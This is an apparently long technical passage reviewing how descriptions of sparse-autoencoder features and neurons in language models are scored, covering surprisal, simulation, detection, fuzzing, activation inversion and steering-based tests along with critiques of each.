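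Some later work with the same pipeline relies on classification. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) has a language model write a description from 40 activating passages of 256 tokens, then has a model tell 50 activating passages from 50 random non-activating ones. One description, about the verb "search" and its variants, got a perfect score even though the feature did not fire on an instance of "Search" in one of the displayed passages. Surprisal scoring with random non-activating snippets could miss the same mistake. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* removes the descriptions, on the grounds that they make it hard to separate the quality of the feature from the quality of the writing. That may be sensible for comparing SAEs, but it doesn't help test whether a particular description is true.

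### The dilution objection

The log-probability of a snippet is a sum over all its tokens, most of which may have nothing to do with the feature. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature described as responding to logical operators and conjunctions, which fires on "plus" in sentences about installation costs, potato bread and a Wonder Woman comic. The simulator found the right token and the description scored 0.73, but the embedding score was 0.43, slightly worse than chance, because the sentences have no topic in common. Surprisal scoring may also struggle here, since the description can make "plus" more probable but doesn't contain information about the sentences' topics.

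One reply is that the baseline removes the irrelevant words. Writing sₜ for the t-th token of the snippet and s₍<ₜ₎ for the tokens before it, the gain is

log p(s | h) − log p(s | h₀) = Σₜ [log p(sₜ | s₍<ₜ₎, h) − log p(sₜ | s₍<ₜ₎, h₀)].

A token whose probability is the same under both descriptions contributes zero to the difference in log-probability, however rare the token is. But in practice any change to the prompt shifts the probability of almost every token a little, and over a long snippet these shifts can add up to more than a real effect on one word.

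The size of the problem depends on the length of the snippet. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a correct description raises the log-probability of one token in each activating snippet by 2 nats. The log-probabilities of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, and changing the description shifts each of them at random with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. If all this variation is independent and normally distributed, and non-activating snippets get only the random shifts, the AUROC is as follows.

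| Snippet length | Raw log-probability | Gain over the baseline | Gain on five tokens around the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 256 tokens | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

Subtracting the baseline helps a lot at 32 tokens but much less at 256. Using more snippets would not raise the AUROC of 0.62 at 256 tokens, because AUROC measures how well single snippets can be told apart. More snippets do make the estimate of the average gain more precise. Over 100 activating snippets of 256 tokens, its standard error is 0.48 nats, so a true gain of 2 nats is about four standard errors above zero. A test on long snippets can therefore show that a description helps even when its AUROC is poor.

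The other reply is to score only the tokens near the activation. This does best in the table, but only because the example places the whole effect on those tokens. In a passage about tax law, a correct description might make "deduction" and "filing" more probable in the first sentence, while the feature fires on a word in the third. By then the scorer can predict tax vocabulary from the passage, so the description adds little, and a narrow window around the activation would miss most of the gain.

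Windows also make the comparison with non-activating snippets harder, because those snippets have no activation to centre on. If the feature fires mainly on nouns and the researcher places the comparison windows at random, the score may partly reflect how nouns respond to a change of prompt. It would be fairer to centre the comparison windows on uses of the same word, such as "plus", that don't activate the feature.

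The published correlations fit the dilution objection but don't prove it. Surprisal agrees least with the scores that depend on particular tokens, as expected if the other words in a snippet dilute the signal from those tokens. But embedding scoring, which doesn't add up log-probabilities, shows nearly the same pattern, correlating at 0.41 with fuzzing and 0.28 with simulation. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from judging whole snippets, whatever the method. For features tied to a single word, it is safest to report the gain both near the activation and on the whole snippet. The whole-snippet gain is the better test when a feature is tied to a topic.

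### Generating text from an activation

Surprisal scoring requires an existing description. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) starts with an activation vector and generates texts that would produce a similar one. If the vector comes from "John is a doctor", the generator might return "Mary is a doctor" and "Alice is a doctor" but not "John hates apples". The shared content suggests that the vector encodes the subject's profession, and the variation in names suggests that it doesn't encode who the subject is.

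Formally, let ẑ be the target vector and z(x) the vector that a text x produces at the same place in the model. The method defines a distribution over texts,

P(x; ẑ) ∝ k(d(z(x), ẑ)),

where d is a distance, usually based on the angle between the vectors, and k is a function that shrinks as the distance grows. Random sentences almost never land close to a given vector, so Luo and colleagues train a generator to write suitable ones. They fine-tune GPT-2 small on the kind of text under study, freeze it, and add layers that feed in the activation. Training these layers maximises

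(1/N) Σᵢ log P_θ(xᵢ; ẑᵢ + rᵢ),

the average log-probability of each original text given its activation plus some random noise rᵢ. Without the noise, the generator tends to memorise the one text that produced the vector. The objective resembles score A, with the activation in place of the description.

Testing a hypothesis requires a function f that assigns a label to any text. It can be a simple rule or a description that a language model applies. The feature consistency rate is the probability that a generated text gets the same label as the original:

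FCR(f) = E₍x̂,ẑ₎ E₍x∼P(x;ẑ)₎ [1 if f(x) = f(x̂), otherwise 0].

Here x̂ is the original text, and the outer average runs over many original texts and their activations.

Luo and colleagues first tried this on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small correctly completes with "John". They examined the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The five heads with the highest consistency for the name "John" were ones that an earlier study had identified as promoting or suppressing that name in the output. Texts generated from another head's activation changed the names freely but mostly kept the object, "drink", even though the object seems irrelevant to the task.

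The generator is also more efficient than that of *InversionView* (2024), an earlier method whose developers applied it to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. On the GPT-2 task, the share of generated texts whose activations fell too far from the target dropped from 10.2 to 3.5 per cent on average, and from 60.5 to 31.7 per cent for the worst head. The method was therefore still unreliable for some heads. According to its abstract listed at the ICML conference in 2026, *InverseScope* extends the method to models of up to 14 billion parameters.

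In a second test, Luo and colleagues compared their method with SAEs at recognising which attribute a prompt asked about, such as the language spoken in a city. Their method was more accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B they tested. But the SAE could use only a single unit to recognise each attribute, while the generator could use the whole activation vector, so the result is weak evidence of how well a description of one SAE unit would do.

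Unlike score A, the consistency rate also rewards broad hypotheses. In another experiment, each prompt showed one of six translation tasks, such as English to French. A function that labels the specific task would agree by chance about one time in six, but one that labels every prompt "contains a translation task" would get a perfect rate even if the activation carried no information. The remedy is again to compare the rate with a baseline, here the rate for texts generated without the activation.

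A generator trained on narrow data can also restrict which descriptions are found, much as a fixed label set does. The GPT-2 generator was trained on templated sentences about people, places and objects, so its samples were unlikely to show that a head responds to sarcasm or legal language. Luo and colleagues report that the method works reliably only on inputs of a few dozen tokens, and that a person must still propose the hypotheses.

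*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these restrictions. Its generator accepts any direction in the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output), including the direction of an SAE unit. The generator is trained first on pairs of directions and texts, then with reinforcement learning that rewards texts whose activations point in the given direction at some token. Anyone can check a generated text by running the original model on it. For activations taken from held-out passages, the first text it wrote reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the target, compared with 0.60 for the best match in a ten-million-token corpus. A separate language model assigned the generated texts slightly higher probability per token than the original passages, so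 the generator did not reach these similarities by writing gibberish.

Batches of eight generated texts activated 89 per cent of held-out SAE features, and for 30 per cent they produced a stronger activation than any text in the corpus. But a language model wrote worse descriptions from these texts than from corpus snippets. One likely reason is that the generated texts are less varied. They show what activates a feature most strongly, while a description also has to cover weaker and more ordinary cases. Generated texts are a good source of hypotheses and counterexamples, but the final score should be computed on a held-out corpus.

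### Predictable text and the model's own use

A high surprisal score shows that a description helps the scorer predict a feature's activating snippets more than it helps with other snippets. It doesn't show how the model under study uses the feature. The score depends on the feature only through which snippets activate it. Two features that fire on the same snippets therefore get the same score for the same description, even if one strongly affects the model's next word and the other has no effect.

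EleutherAI gives an example of a feature whose role is clearer from its output than from the tokens it fires on. In Pythia, a small open model, the feature fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks, but its true description is "this feature promotes gendered pronouns". Surprisal scoring might still detect part of this effect if the snippets run past the activation and include the pronouns that follow. But the gain in likelihood would show only that pronouns tend to follow the activation in the corpus, not whether the feature promotes them or merely responds to the same context.

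InverseScope has the same limit, since information can be present in an activation without affecting the output. Luo and colleagues' translation experiment is stronger because it adds a causal test. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention outputs of layers 13 to 15 consistently encoded the task but not the word to translate, which appeared from layer 16. Copying the model's activations into a prompt with no examples made it translate a new word correctly, but only over a narrow range of layers that matched the range where the task appeared without the word. This showed that the model could use the task information that the consistency rates had suggested was there.

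Likelihood can also test more directly whether a model uses what an explanation describes, if the likelihood comes from that model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses explanations to predict the strengths of SAE features, rebuilds the model's activations from those predictions, and measures how well the model then predicts text. If the explanations miss something the model relies on, the model's loss rises. In GPT-2 small, this procedure accounted for more of the model's performance than explaining pairs of adjacent tokens would. However, the explanations were token patterns generated automatically by a method called N2G, and the test scored them all together. Applying the test to free-form descriptions would first require using them to predict feature strengths on every token.

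## Evidence from predicting activations

Predicting a feature's activations from its description is also a test in its own right, and is older than surprisal scoring. A model is given the text and the description, but not the activations, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The researcher then compares these predictions with the real activations.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this test, which they called simulation, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read the five excerpts that most activated it, out of 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, and wrote a short description. GPT-4 was also the simulator, which received the description and an excerpt without its activations.

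For every token, the simulator assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 stands for the neuron's strongest activation. The predicted activation b of token t is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

bₜ = Σₖ k · p(k | description, excerpt, t).

Simulation therefore uses the scorer's token probabilities too, but they are probabilities of activation levels and not of the excerpt's words. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations aₜ over all tokens in the scoring excerpts:

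r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √[Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (bₜ − b̄)²].

A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation r unchanged, so the simulator has to predict the relative strengths of the activations correctly, but not their scale.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. During the project, co-author Leo Gao found a neuron for "don't stop" and was the first to notice that the descriptions were too broad.

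The choice of scoring excerpts helps explain why broad descriptions can do well. The usual set mixes the excerpts with the highest activations and a few random ones, which is why EleutherAI calls simulation biased toward recall. The invented "stop" corpus shows the effect if we assume that the feature always fires with the same strength and the simulator applies every description perfectly. The scoring set has 12 snippets with "don't stop", eight with "won't stop" and five random ones, which probably don't contain "stop". "The word stop" scores 1.00 on this set and "stop after don't" scores 0.77. Over the whole corpus, at 32 tokens per snippet, the broad description drops to 0.32 while the narrow one stays at 0.77.

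Real descriptions can also score well while fitting texts that do not activate the neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the descriptions of the best-scored 0.6 per cent of GPT-2 XL neurons and found a precision of 0.64, so about a third of the texts that fit a description failed to activate its neuron.

### A trained describer and simulator

Simulating activations with a large prompted model is slow and expensive, which limits how many descriptions a researcher can try for each feature. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce trained smaller models to write descriptions and simulate activations, and described all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

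Their corpus combined a million chat conversations with ten billion tokens of web text. They split it into three equal parts, for writing descriptions, choosing among them and testing the chosen ones. The describer, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, received 10 to 20 strongly activating excerpts with the active tokens in brackets and wrote 25 candidate descriptions per neuron. The simulator was Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned to output an activation level from 0 to 10 at every token. Each candidate's score was again a Pearson correlation, computed on the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from the second part of the corpus and five random ones.

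Trying many candidate descriptions helps because their quality varies widely. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The average best score followed a power law in the number of candidates, and most of the improvement came from the first few.

On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored an average of 0.61 on the third part of the corpus, against 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert could also use the simulator's score to revise descriptions, but wrote only about three per neuron, so the automated method had many more attempts. The simulator had also learned from machine-written descriptions, which might favour them. With an ordinary prompted Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the automated descriptions still led, with an average of 0.38 against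 0.34.

Choosing the best of 25 descriptions inflates the winning score, but only slightly here. For 100 random neurons, scores on the second and third parts differed by 0.04 on average. Choi and colleagues raise a more serious worry that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between wordings and activations that mean nothing to a human reader. It could then give a high score to a description that tells people little about the neuron.

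The whole job cost about 21,000 dollars, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Its scores are not directly comparable with the average of 0.151 for the GPT-2 XL descriptions, because the two projects used different models, corpora and simulators. When Choi and colleagues gave their describer its examples in the older format, the scores fell but still exceeded 0.151.

### Detection and fuzzing

SAE features are zero on almost every token, so most of what a simulator has to get right is whether the feature fires at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a description as a yes/no classifier. In detection, the scorer reads the description and five shuffled snippets, and returns a 1 for each snippet that it expects to activate the feature and a 0 for each of the others. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating snippets, the score is

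accuracy = ½ (share of activating snippets marked 1 + share of non-activating snippets marked 0).

Fuzzing works the same way, except that each snippet has marked tokens. The marks are correct in some snippets and wrong in others, and the scorer returns a 1 only if every marked token fits the description.

Guessing scores 0.5 on both fuzzing and detection, and descriptions assigned to features at random scored a median of 0.51. The real descriptions of Gemma 2 9B features scored medians of about 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Descriptions of features from an SAE with random weights scored medians of 0.55 and 0.54. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 snippets each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost an estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

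A description can score well on one test and poorly on another. "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as such a verb, but most English sentences contain one, so the description didn't help it tell which snippets would activate the feature. Another feature's description mentioned web addresses with query parameters and scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The wrong marks were easy to reject because they mostly fell outside web addresses, but the simulator had to predict which part of the address would activate the feature.

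Because a yes-or-no judgment takes little compute, the scoring set can cover the feature's whole activation range instead of just the top, which changes which descriptions score well. The description of buffers written from top activations alone scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the looser one written from the whole range, which included "Buffy", scored 0.95 and 0.93. For a feature about food, the top activations gave the better description, "food and leftovers", which scored 0.89 on both tests. Examples from the whole range produced a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54. Either way of choosing examples can produce a poor description, so both need a test on the full range.

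Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 descriptions against 700 snippets. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59, while surprisal had a correlation of 0.34. The top rating was for a description that accounts for the activation of the tokens, which gives token-level scores an advantage. However, detection is not a token-level score, and its correlation was still much higher than surprisal's.

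### Descriptions as hypotheses about an outcome

A description can also predict something other than the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for finding properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. The method converts each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers with an embedding model and trains an SAE on these vectors. A regression that sets most weights to zero then selects the SAE units that best predict the outcome. A language model reads texts that activate each selected unit and describes what they share. Two of the resulting hypotheses were that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks and that headlines asking the reader a question get fewer.

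The argument for this detour through features is a short inequality. Let Z be 1 when the unit fires and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 when a text fits the description, and let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1. The separation S(Z) is the absolute difference between the average outcome with Z = 1 and with Z = 0, and S(Ẑ) is the same for the description. Movva and colleagues prove that

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]).

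So if a unit predicts the outcome and the description matches the unit closely enough, the description must predict the outcome too. Suppose the average outcome is 0.30 when the unit fires and 0.10 when it doesn't, and that the unit and the description each cover 5 per cent of the texts. With recall and precision of 0.9, δ is about 0.105, so the average outcome must differ by at least 0.095 between texts that fit the description and texts that don't. With recall and precision of 0.8, δ exceeds 0.20 and the description is no longer guaranteed to predict the outcome, although it may still predict it well.

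On synthetic datasets with known answers, HypotheSAEs beat every competing method by at least 0.06 in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On held-out data from three real tasks (headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews), 45 of its 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, while no other method had more than 24. Chance cannot explain this result, because only about three of 60 useless hypotheses would pass a 5 per cent significance threshold.

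These results are good evidence that descriptions of SAE units can capture something true about new text. They are weaker evidence that the descriptions are faithful to the units, because the final test compares the descriptions with clicks and doesn't involve the units. A description can misstate what its unit responds to and still be right about what people click on. Also, the SAE was trained on embeddings of whole texts, not on a model's internal activations during next-token prediction.

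### Agents that write, test and revise

The describer in Transluce's pipeline writes its candidate descriptions once and does not revise them. Bills and colleagues had already raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, then having it revise the description based on the activations on those examples. Two systems from 2026 repeat these steps in a loop.

InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature according to its hypothesis and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model and uses the failures to revise the hypothesis. For one feature, the starting description was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the text was in informal French, which the description had missed. When different hypotheses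 do about equally well, the agent reports all of them and flags the feature as having several meanings.

Each hypothesis is ranked on seven metrics, and the one with the lowest average rank wins. The metrics are detection, fuzzing, "surprisal", embedding similarity, a language model's overall rating, and the p-value and effect size of the difference in activation between the two groups of prompts. Some of the names are misleading. For surprisal, a language model rates how well each prompt coheres with the hypothesis, and the metric compares the two groups' average ratings, without using log-probabilities. For fuzzing, one or two random tokens in an activating prompt are highlighted, and the hypothesis scores higher if the scorer accepts them as the cause of the activation. An exact description of a feature that fires on a single word should usually fail that test.

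The reported benefits of revision are also hard to interpret because each comparison included one original description and four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80 per cent of the time. A revised description came first for 83.3 per cent of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent's model, 79.2 per cent of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 63.5 per cent of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini. The first two results are therefore close to chance, and with GPT-4o mini the original came first more often than chance would predict. Revision may still have helped, as it did in the French case, but a fair comparison would test one final revision against the original on fresh text.

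The second system, from September 2026, is the dual-end agent of Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, so called because it describes both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. For the input side, a language model reads the hypothesis and writes a set P of prompts that should activate the feature and a set B of closely related prompts that should not. With f(x) for the feature's activation on prompt x and τ for a threshold, which the system recomputes for each hypothesis, the two scores are

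activation coverage = share of prompts in P with f(x) > τ,

boundary rejection = share of prompts in B with f(x) ≤ τ.

The input score is their harmonic mean, so a hypothesis needs good results on both to score well. The agent's input score was 91.4 per cent across 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 78.3 per cent for SAGE, an earlier agent.

Activation coverage is a kind of precision, despite its name, because it measures how many of the texts that fit the hypothesis activate the feature. It heavily penalises the overly broad hypothesis "the word stop", whereas simulation often does not. Only boundary rejection can expose a hypothesis that is too narrow, and only if the language model generates the right near miss. For the hypothesis "stop after don't", that would be "won't stop". If one boundary prompt in five contains "won't stop" and the other four don't activate the feature, the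 input score is still 0.89.

Liu and colleagues report a case in which an incomplete hypothesis got a perfect score. The 45 corpus examples available for a feature in layer 18 mostly contained the English word "the". The agent fed the model nearly every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and 22 of them activated the feature, including "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel". Its final hypothesis was that the feature detects Italian prepositional articles, which combine a preposition with "the". This scored 1.0 on both activation coverage and boundary rejection, but it doesn't explain the English examples. Two of the strongest activations in the agent's scan were "InThe" at 40.25 and "inthe" at 29.00, well above "Nei" at 21.75. The scan had found words for "in the" in several languages, but the hypothesis covered only the Italian ones.

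The search method is useful because it can find behaviour that a corpus sample could easily miss. A different feature stayed at zero on every token in the vocabulary, but fired on 39 of them, such as "soundness" and "flawless", when the agent put "Despite" in front. The problem is scoring the hypothesis only on prompts that a model wrote from it. When activation coverage is low, the agent is told to narrow the hypothesis and rewrite the activating prompts, and both changes can raise the score without explaining more of the feature's behaviour. A held-out sample of activating snippets from a corpus would have exposed the flaw in the Italian hypothesis.

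### Choosing the non-activating snippets

Error rates are easier to interpret than gains in log-probability, because the size of a gain depends on how often the feature fires. An error rate might show that a scorer given the description misses 10 of 100 activating snippets and wrongly accepts 5 of 100 others. Predicting activations is also easier for the scorer, which only has to recognise text that fits the description.

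However, the result depends on which non-activating snippets the researcher picks. Score A penalises a description that is too broad using activating snippets alone, but a classifier's score drops only if the test includes non-activating snippets that it wrongly accepts. "The word stop" would again look excellent against random snippets, but no better than chance against non-activating snippets that contain "stop".

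Random snippets are even less informative when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature fires on one snippet in 1,000, and predictions from its description are correct for 95 per cent of activating snippets and 95 per cent of non-activating ones. Across the corpus, false alarms outnumber correct detections by more than 50 to 1, so precision is about 2 per cent. Even if a test on 100 random snippets produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, and precision as low as 3 per cent.

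Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions did not distinguish between similar features, so using harder non-activating snippets can lower accuracy considerably. Accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing where those snippets came from, since 0.75 against near misses may reflect a better description than 0.95 against random text.

Hard snippets reveal particular confusions but don't show how often these occur in ordinary text. To measure precision directly, a researcher can search the held-out corpus for snippets that fit the description and count how many activate the feature. The search takes little compute when a keyword can narrow it. For an abstract description of a rare feature, a language model might have to read a thousand snippets to find one that fits.

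## Evidence from intervening on the feature

A description can predict a feature's activations perfectly and still miss the feature's effect on the model's output, since a model may compute something and then not use it. To measure that effect, a researcher has to change the feature while the model runs and see which text becomes more probable. Score C compares the change in probability for snippets that fit the description with the change for snippets that don't.

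### Running the test

A person or a language model first sorts held-out snippets by whether they fit the description, without seeing the activations. The model under study then processes every snippet twice, once as usual and once with the feature strengthened or removed. If the description is right about the feature's effect, strengthening the feature should raise the log-probability of the fitting snippets relative to the others, and removing it should do the opposite.

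Score C takes its log-probabilities from the model under study, so unlike surprisal scoring, it doesn't depend on how well a second model can use a description to predict text.

There are several ways to change a feature. If x is the activation vector at a token and v is the feature's direction, rescaled to length 1, a researcher can

- add a fixed amount: x + λv
- replace the existing component: x − (x·v)v + λv
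- multiply the existing component: x + α(x·v)v

Replacing the component with λ = 0 removes the direction, and so does multiplying with α = −1.

Removing the feature has the most effect at tokens where it is already strong, so this tests whether the model relies on the feature in ordinary text. Adding a fixed amount of the feature at every token, including those where it would never fire, tests what effects it can have. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two features carry the same information, removing one may change little even though strengthening it changes a lot.

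### On-topic and off-topic documents

The closest published test steers whole topics instead of single features. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez et al., 2025) introduces Mechanistic Topic Models, which find recurring themes in a collection of documents. Older topic models look for words that tend to occur together, while Mechanistic Topic Models count how often each SAE feature fires strongly. A topic is therefore a list of weights over features, and its description comes from the features' existing descriptions. For example, one topic from summaries of US congressional bills gave high weights to features about immigration status, government policy and labour conditions. The features came from layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B.

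To steer towards a topic, Zheng and colleagues add up the directions wᵢ of its features, using the topic's weights βᵢ, and rescale the result to length 1:

s = Σᵢ βᵢwᵢ / ‖Σᵢ βᵢwᵢ‖.

They then replace the model's own component along s with λs, at every layer and every token. For each topic they take three to ten documents strongly associated with it, and as many random documents strongly associated with other topics. The score is

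Δℓ(λ) = (1/S) Σᵢ log [p(dᵢ⁺; λ) / p(dᵢ⁻; λ)],

where dᵢ⁺ is an on-topic document, dᵢ⁻ is an off-topic one and S is the number of pairs.

Averaged over topics, Δℓ was negative at λ = 0, where the intervention removes the topic, and became positive as λ rose. A correct hypothesis should produce this pattern under score C. These topics came from an adapted version of latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model. Topics from BERTopic, a clustering method, didn't always show the positive shift. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the cause is how BERTopic weights features, but they haven't confirmed it.

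The formula doesn't subtract the unsteered log-probabilities, so a negative value for a single topic at λ = 0 might mean only that its documents are longer or harder to predict than the others. This affects the average across topics less, because each topic's documents are also in the off-topic pool for the other topics, so differences in difficulty should roughly cancel.

The experiment also compared the full direction with directions built from only the top 1, 5 or 10 features of each topic. The full direction gave the largest differences, so the top few features don't account for all of a topic's effect on the text. But the comparison favours the full direction, because the weights that pick out the on-topic documents depend on all the features. A fair test of a single feature would use documents that fit that feature's description.

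Δℓ also does not test whether a topic's description is correct. The documents come from the collection used to find the topics, and nobody sorted them by description, so a completely wrong description would not change Δℓ.

A second experiment did use the descriptions. The model continued the prompt "A text about" with and without steering, and GPT-4o mini chose the continuation that better matched a one-sentence summary of the topic. It chose the steered text in 84 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the collection, against 50 per cent by chance. The BERTopic topics scored 85 to 99 per cent, despite their mixed results on likelihood. Steering can apparently make a model write about a topic without making existing documents on that topic more probable, possibly because GPT-4o mini needs only a few on-topic words to choose a text, while a document's likelihood depends on every word in it.

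### Four features and machine-written text

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a likelihood test to four individual features, which concerned machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and COVID-19. They had fine-tuned a language model to work better with an existing SAE, and wanted to know whether steering the tuned model was more effective than steering the original.

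For each feature, GPT-4o mini received a description and some example texts, then wrote new positive texts of about twelve words each. The negative texts were Arabic tweets, medical facts, recipes, Shakespeare quotations and legal texts. Chen and colleagues multiplied the feature's component and measured how the mean log-likelihood per token changed, on a scale where the original values run from 0 to 100. They chose the steering strength by looking for a large increase on positive texts and a small one on medical facts, then tested it on the other negative texts. They did this separately for the tuned and original models.

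The table gives the tuned model's change minus the original model's change, with 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| Feature | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.86 ± 0.82 | −0.84 ± 0.43 |
| San Francisco | 0.97 ± 0.76 | 0.06 ± 0.20 |
| Donald Trump | 2.50 ± 0.56 | 0.20 ± 0.40 |
| COVID-19 | 0.44 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.06 |

All four intervals for positive texts exclude zero, the one for machine learning only barely, so the tuned model responds more strongly to these features on the texts they should affect. But each figure is a difference between two models, so 0.97 could come from increases of 1.97 and 1 or of 20.97 and 20. The figures are therefore only weak evidence about how well the four descriptions capture the features' effects, although they are good evidence about the tuning.

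The positive texts also differ from a natural held-out corpus. GPT-4o mini wrote them to match the description, so they are likely to be typical cases. Generated sentences about San Francisco will probably almost all name the city or a landmark, whereas a news article may mention it once in several paragraphs. The texts are also short, so dilution is much less of a problem than in a 256-token passage. Like the dual-end agent's prompts, they can't reveal effects that the description leaves out, such as a possible increase in the probability of text about earthquakes from the San Francisco feature.

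Machine-written texts are useful for a feature that hardly ever fires in a corpus, because a researcher can produce hundreds of them. It would be reasonable to use them to choose the steering strength and to keep natural text for the final score.

The negative texts, Arabic tweets and Shakespeare, differ from short English sentences about Donald Trump in language, style and period as well as topic, so any of these differences could explain a gap between the groups. Because COVID-19 is a medical subject, a strength chosen to avoid affecting the medical facts was probably weak for the COVID-19 feature, which might help explain why that feature had the smallest difference.

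### When inputs and outputs need different descriptions

A description can pass every activation-based test and still fail on Score C. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they strengthened it, the model wrote more about war. Phrases like "bidding war" and "trade war" connect the two topics. The feature promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, which a description of only the text it fires on, or only its effect on the output, would not convey.

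Two methods describe a feature by its outputs. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into next-token scores, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. It needs only one matrix multiplication per feature and no corpus. The second strengthens the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then turns each list into a description.

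Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against outputs by steering the described feature and two random features while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". A language model then read the description and picked the matching set of texts from the three, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, it picked the right set in 49.2 per cent of cases using descriptions written from activating text and 56.5 per cent using descriptions from the output matrix. The output-matrix descriptions had no such advantage for SAE features in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B (the layers that contain its neurons), where the figures were 49.6 and 48.2 per cent.

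The output-based descriptions usually did worse at predicting activations. For the same Llama features, 56.4 per cent of the activation-based descriptions passed a test on newly written sentences, compared with 20.2 per cent of those from the output matrix. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma features. They judged 41 per cent of the pairs similar. In 23 per cent, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example, and in another 23 per cent the output description was a broader version of the input one. The remaining 13 per cent had no clear relation. Only descriptions that passed both tests were eligible, so a bad description can't explain these disagreements.

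Output descriptions can also help with SAE features that never fire on the corpus used to describe them. Methods that need activating snippets cannot score these "dead" features. Prompts built from output descriptions and the tokens those descriptions were based on activated 62 per cent of the dead features in Gemma's residual stream, but only 9.1 per cent of those in its MLP layers.

Paulo and colleagues had earlier proposed intervention scoring, which tests a description against steered text using log-probability. The model continues some prompts with and without steering, and a scorer reads the continuations. With g′ for a steered continuation and g for an unsteered one, the score is the average of

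log p(h | g′) − log p(h | g).

This is score B applied to generated text. Both terms contain the same description, so its prior probability cancels and short, common descriptions gain no advantage. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the results correlated negatively with several activation-based scores. If so, a good detection score cannot substitute for testing what a feature does.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe that correlation as weak and suggest that such mismatches arise because many features specialise in either inputs or outputs. For 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they used the output matrix to list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list.

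The output score measures whether steering actually promotes the listed tokens. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the feature is raised by ten times the strength of the most active feature. Let p be the probability of the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction, r its rank and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Then

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p,

S_out = P(with steering) − P(without steering).

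The output score subtracts probabilities rather than their logarithms, so it favors features that make a token dominate the prediction. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6 nats to its log-probability but only about 0.01 to the score, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.7 nats and about 0.4 to the score. The score also doesn't use a free-form description, so it can show that a feature promotes "hair" but not whether "descriptions of people's appearance" would be a better account.

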